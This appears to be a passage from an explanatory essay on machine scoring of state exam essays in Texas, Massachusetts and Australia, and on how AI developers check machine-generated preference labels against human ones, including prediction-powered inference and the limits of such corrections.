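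Several districts had already gone to court to block school ratings based partly on the 2024 scores. In July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), mainly because they had offered no expert testimony against the state's. The court also observed that a rescore shows whether a machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of a single essay, but a consistent gap between machine and human scores over a large random sample would show that one scores more harshly than the other. The largest such gap on an essay in 2024 was in third grade, where the engine's scores for spelling, grammar and the like averaged 1.39 out of 4 and people's averaged 1.54. That gap was within the agency's limit and far too small to explain four-point changes.

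Low scores caused another dispute in 2026. Cave (2026), in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, reports that about half of third-graders got zero on the essay and none got 9 or 10 out of 10. Cave lists the scoring engine, the question and the scoring guide as possible causes. If the agency routed essays as it had in 2024, people set the final score on more than a quarter of them and also gave no 9s or 10s, which suggests the engine was not the only cause. According to the Dallas Observer, agency officials had blamed the scoring guide for an earlier rise in zeros.

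Since December 2025, the agency has automatically rescored essays when a student is one point below the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, will require something similar from the 2027–28 school year. Rescoring helps students who narrowly missed a level, but the agency learns little from it about the engine's accuracy, because it doesn't rescore those who narrowly reached one. Appeals have the same limitation, since people have little reason to pay $50 to dispute a score that is too high.

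Simple scoring rules need human checks too. The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 Texas students gained credit in 2026 after experts reread answers of a word or a short phrase. The essay engine did not score these answers. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". Nine schools and five districts got better ratings as a result.

### A fault that a 10% check missed

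A machine scores the essays in Massachusetts's state exam, MCAS, and a person rescores 10% of them. In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell noticed that some students' marks didn't fit their essays. An administrator reread three. Two were off by one and two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 but in her view deserved a 6. The state's contractor investigated, and about 1,400 of 750,000 essays turned out to have wrong scores, which the state attributed to a temporary technical issue, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

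If people had reread a random 10%, their 75,000 essays would have included about 140 of the faulty ones. Even if all 140 counted as disagreements, the overall agreement rate would have dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A list of the largest gaps between machine and human scores could have exposed the fault, because a 0 against a 6 is rare in ordinary scoring. Similarly, a developer who has people check preference labels could read the pairs where a human label conflicts with a confident machine label, instead of only calculating the average agreement rate.

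A trial before the exam would probably have missed this fault, since it was temporary. An advance trial would probably also miss a shift in a judge's severity when its provider releases a new version. Checking current labels might catch such problems.

### Australia's decision

Australia collected strong evidence for machine scoring and then decided against it. Each year, people spend months marking about 900,000 writing scripts from NAPLAN, the national test of literacy and numeracy. In *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz tested a scoring engine that had to give separate marks for ten criteria, such as ideas, cohesion and punctuation.

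In the first study, students wrote 6,466 stories and persuasive essays on four topics. Two groups of experienced markers scored every script, and a third group, made up of supervisors, supplied the marks used to train the engine. The researchers kept about a third of the scripts for the final test. The engine's total marks typically correlated at .85 with the supervisors' marks, compared with .86 for a group of experienced markers. The engine failed five of 120 checks on individual criteria.

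Lazendic and colleagues slightly overstated how close these correlations were to the test's reliability of .95. They compared it with .92 and .93, which are the square roots of the correlations, when they should have used the correlations themselves, .85 and .86. This doesn't affect the comparison between the markers and the engine. The engine's marks for different criteria were more closely related to one another than the human marks were, which matters because teachers use the separate marks to decide what a class should practise.

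Teachers' unions opposed the plan, and the New South Wales Teachers Federation commissioned a critical report from Perelman. By January 2018 Australia's education ministers had ruled out machine marking of the writing test. They did so despite the nearly equal agreement, which fits Kane's view that supporting an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using the score.

### What AI developers disclose

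AI developers publish much less about their labels than Texas does about its essays. One of the more detailed accounts is in the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, in the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. To train a reward model for helpfulness, the company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two answers to each prompt four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones, which left 66,000 pairs. These are sensible precautions against order bias and length bias, but the paper doesn't report how often the labels agreed with people's judgments.

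The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 rank its own answers against written rubrics, some of them by company staff, according to its technical report (July 2025). Training on tasks with checkable answers kept improving the model's judgment. Because this correction came from answer keys instead of human raters, it is unclear how well the improvement carried over to questions of taste or tact.

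Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes safety training in which part of the reward came from a model fitted to human preferences and part from a model that graded answers against rubrics. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company has also said it pays people to choose between answers.

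None of these accounts gives the details that Texas published: what share of labels came from a machine, how many labels a person checked, how the company chose those labels, and how often the person and the machine agreed. The companies may well have this information internally, but an outsider can't tell whether a developer checks one label in ten or one in 100,000, or whether people see a random sample or only the pairs that a machine flagged.

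### Correcting an average with 500 human labels

A random sample of human labels can reveal a machine's bias and also correct the average of its scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this correction, called prediction-powered inference, in a 2023 paper of that name.

Suppose a machine judge compares two policies on 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers policy A's answer in 60% of them. People then label 500 further pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels these too. On the 500 pairs, the judge picks A four percentage points more often than people do. The corrected estimate is

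60% − 4% = 56%

This estimate has no systematic error as a measure of what those raters would choose, however biased the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. Its variance is

Var(M) / N + Var(M − H) / n

where M is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if it doesn't, H is the same for the human label, N is the 10,000 machine-labelled pairs, and n is the 500 checked pairs. With so many machine labels the first term is tiny, so nearly everything depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree:

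| Method | Disagreement | Standard error | Worth this many human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Simple correction | 25% | 2.3 points | about 470 |
| Simple correction | 10% | 1.5 points | about 1,120 |

If the machine and human labels disagree 25% of the time, adding 10,000 machine labels with the simple correction gives an estimate no more precise than the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree 10% of the time, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,100 human labels. A million more machine labels would raise this only to about 1,250, because the uncertainty in the correction would remain.

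A later version of the method gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the 500 human labels are then worth about 650 if the judge disagrees with people on 25% of the pairs, and about 1,270 if it disagrees on 10%. This makes the later version the better choice, though the gain at 25% is still modest.

The correction also takes the human labels as the standard. Recall the raters who agreed with each other 70% of the time and were each right 81.6% of the time. If A's answer really is better in 60% of pairs, those raters will choose it in

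0.6 × 0.816 + 0.4 × 0.184 = 56.3%

of pairs. A perfect judge would report 60%, and the method would "correct" it to about 56%. The corrected figure is a good estimate of how often these raters would choose A, which may be what the developer wants to know, but a worse estimate of how often A is better.

### The limit of a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on such methods in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper presented in 2025. They considered a developer who uses many machine verdicts and a few trusted labels to estimate how often a model's answers are correct. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods cannot cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The savings they found in practice were even smaller.

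For example, suppose a strong model gets 10% of answers wrong and the judge grades 10% of all answers incorrectly. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer but also flags an equal number of correct ones, so half of its flags are false. Each human label is then worth about 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge's error rate stays equal to the model's as models improve, this best-case value approaches 2 but never reaches it.

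The limit applies only to right-or-wrong verdicts from a judge that is no more accurate than the model. It doesn't apply to the 10% example above, where the judge matched the human label on 90% of pairs and the share to estimate was only 56%. Developers with a good judge can therefore save more than half of their human labels when they compare two similar policies, but not when they test a new model that is better than any available judge.

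A machine judge saves almost no human labeling when harms are rare and people check answers at random. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and a judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags one safe answer in 100. Adding the judge's scores would make a random sample of human checks only as informative as a sample about 1.1 times as large. It would work far better to have people read every flagged answer and a sample of the others, much as Texas sends unusual essays to experts.

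### Why the training labels stay wrong

A corrected average helps show which policy is better, but it doesn't fix the individual labels. In the example with 10% disagreement, about 1,000 of the 10,000 machine labels differ from what a rater would have chosen. With a four-point excess in favour of A, about 700 of these labels wrongly favour A and 300 wrongly favour B. The correction reveals the difference of 400, but not which labels are wrong.

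Flipping 400 randomly chosen A labels to B would bring the average to 56% but raise the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to about 1,300. Only 700 of the 6,000 A labels are wrong, so the flips would correct about 47 labels and make about 353 correct ones wrong.

A reward model learns from each pair, as Liu and colleagues explain, so correcting the average wouldn't stop it from picking up a bias such as a preference for length. Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel in an average. If a judge wrongly favours A by 12 points on medical questions and B by 4 points on an equal number of legal ones, its average error is 4 points towards A, and correcting both sets by that amount would leave both wrong.

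Developers can instead use the human labels to correct the fitting of the reward model, or mix them into its training data. Either approach can correct only patterns that the human sample is large enough to reveal. With 500 checked pairs and 10% disagreement, developers have 50 disagreements to learn from. If medical questions make up 5% of the data, about 25 of the checked pairs will be medical, and two or three of those will be disagreements.
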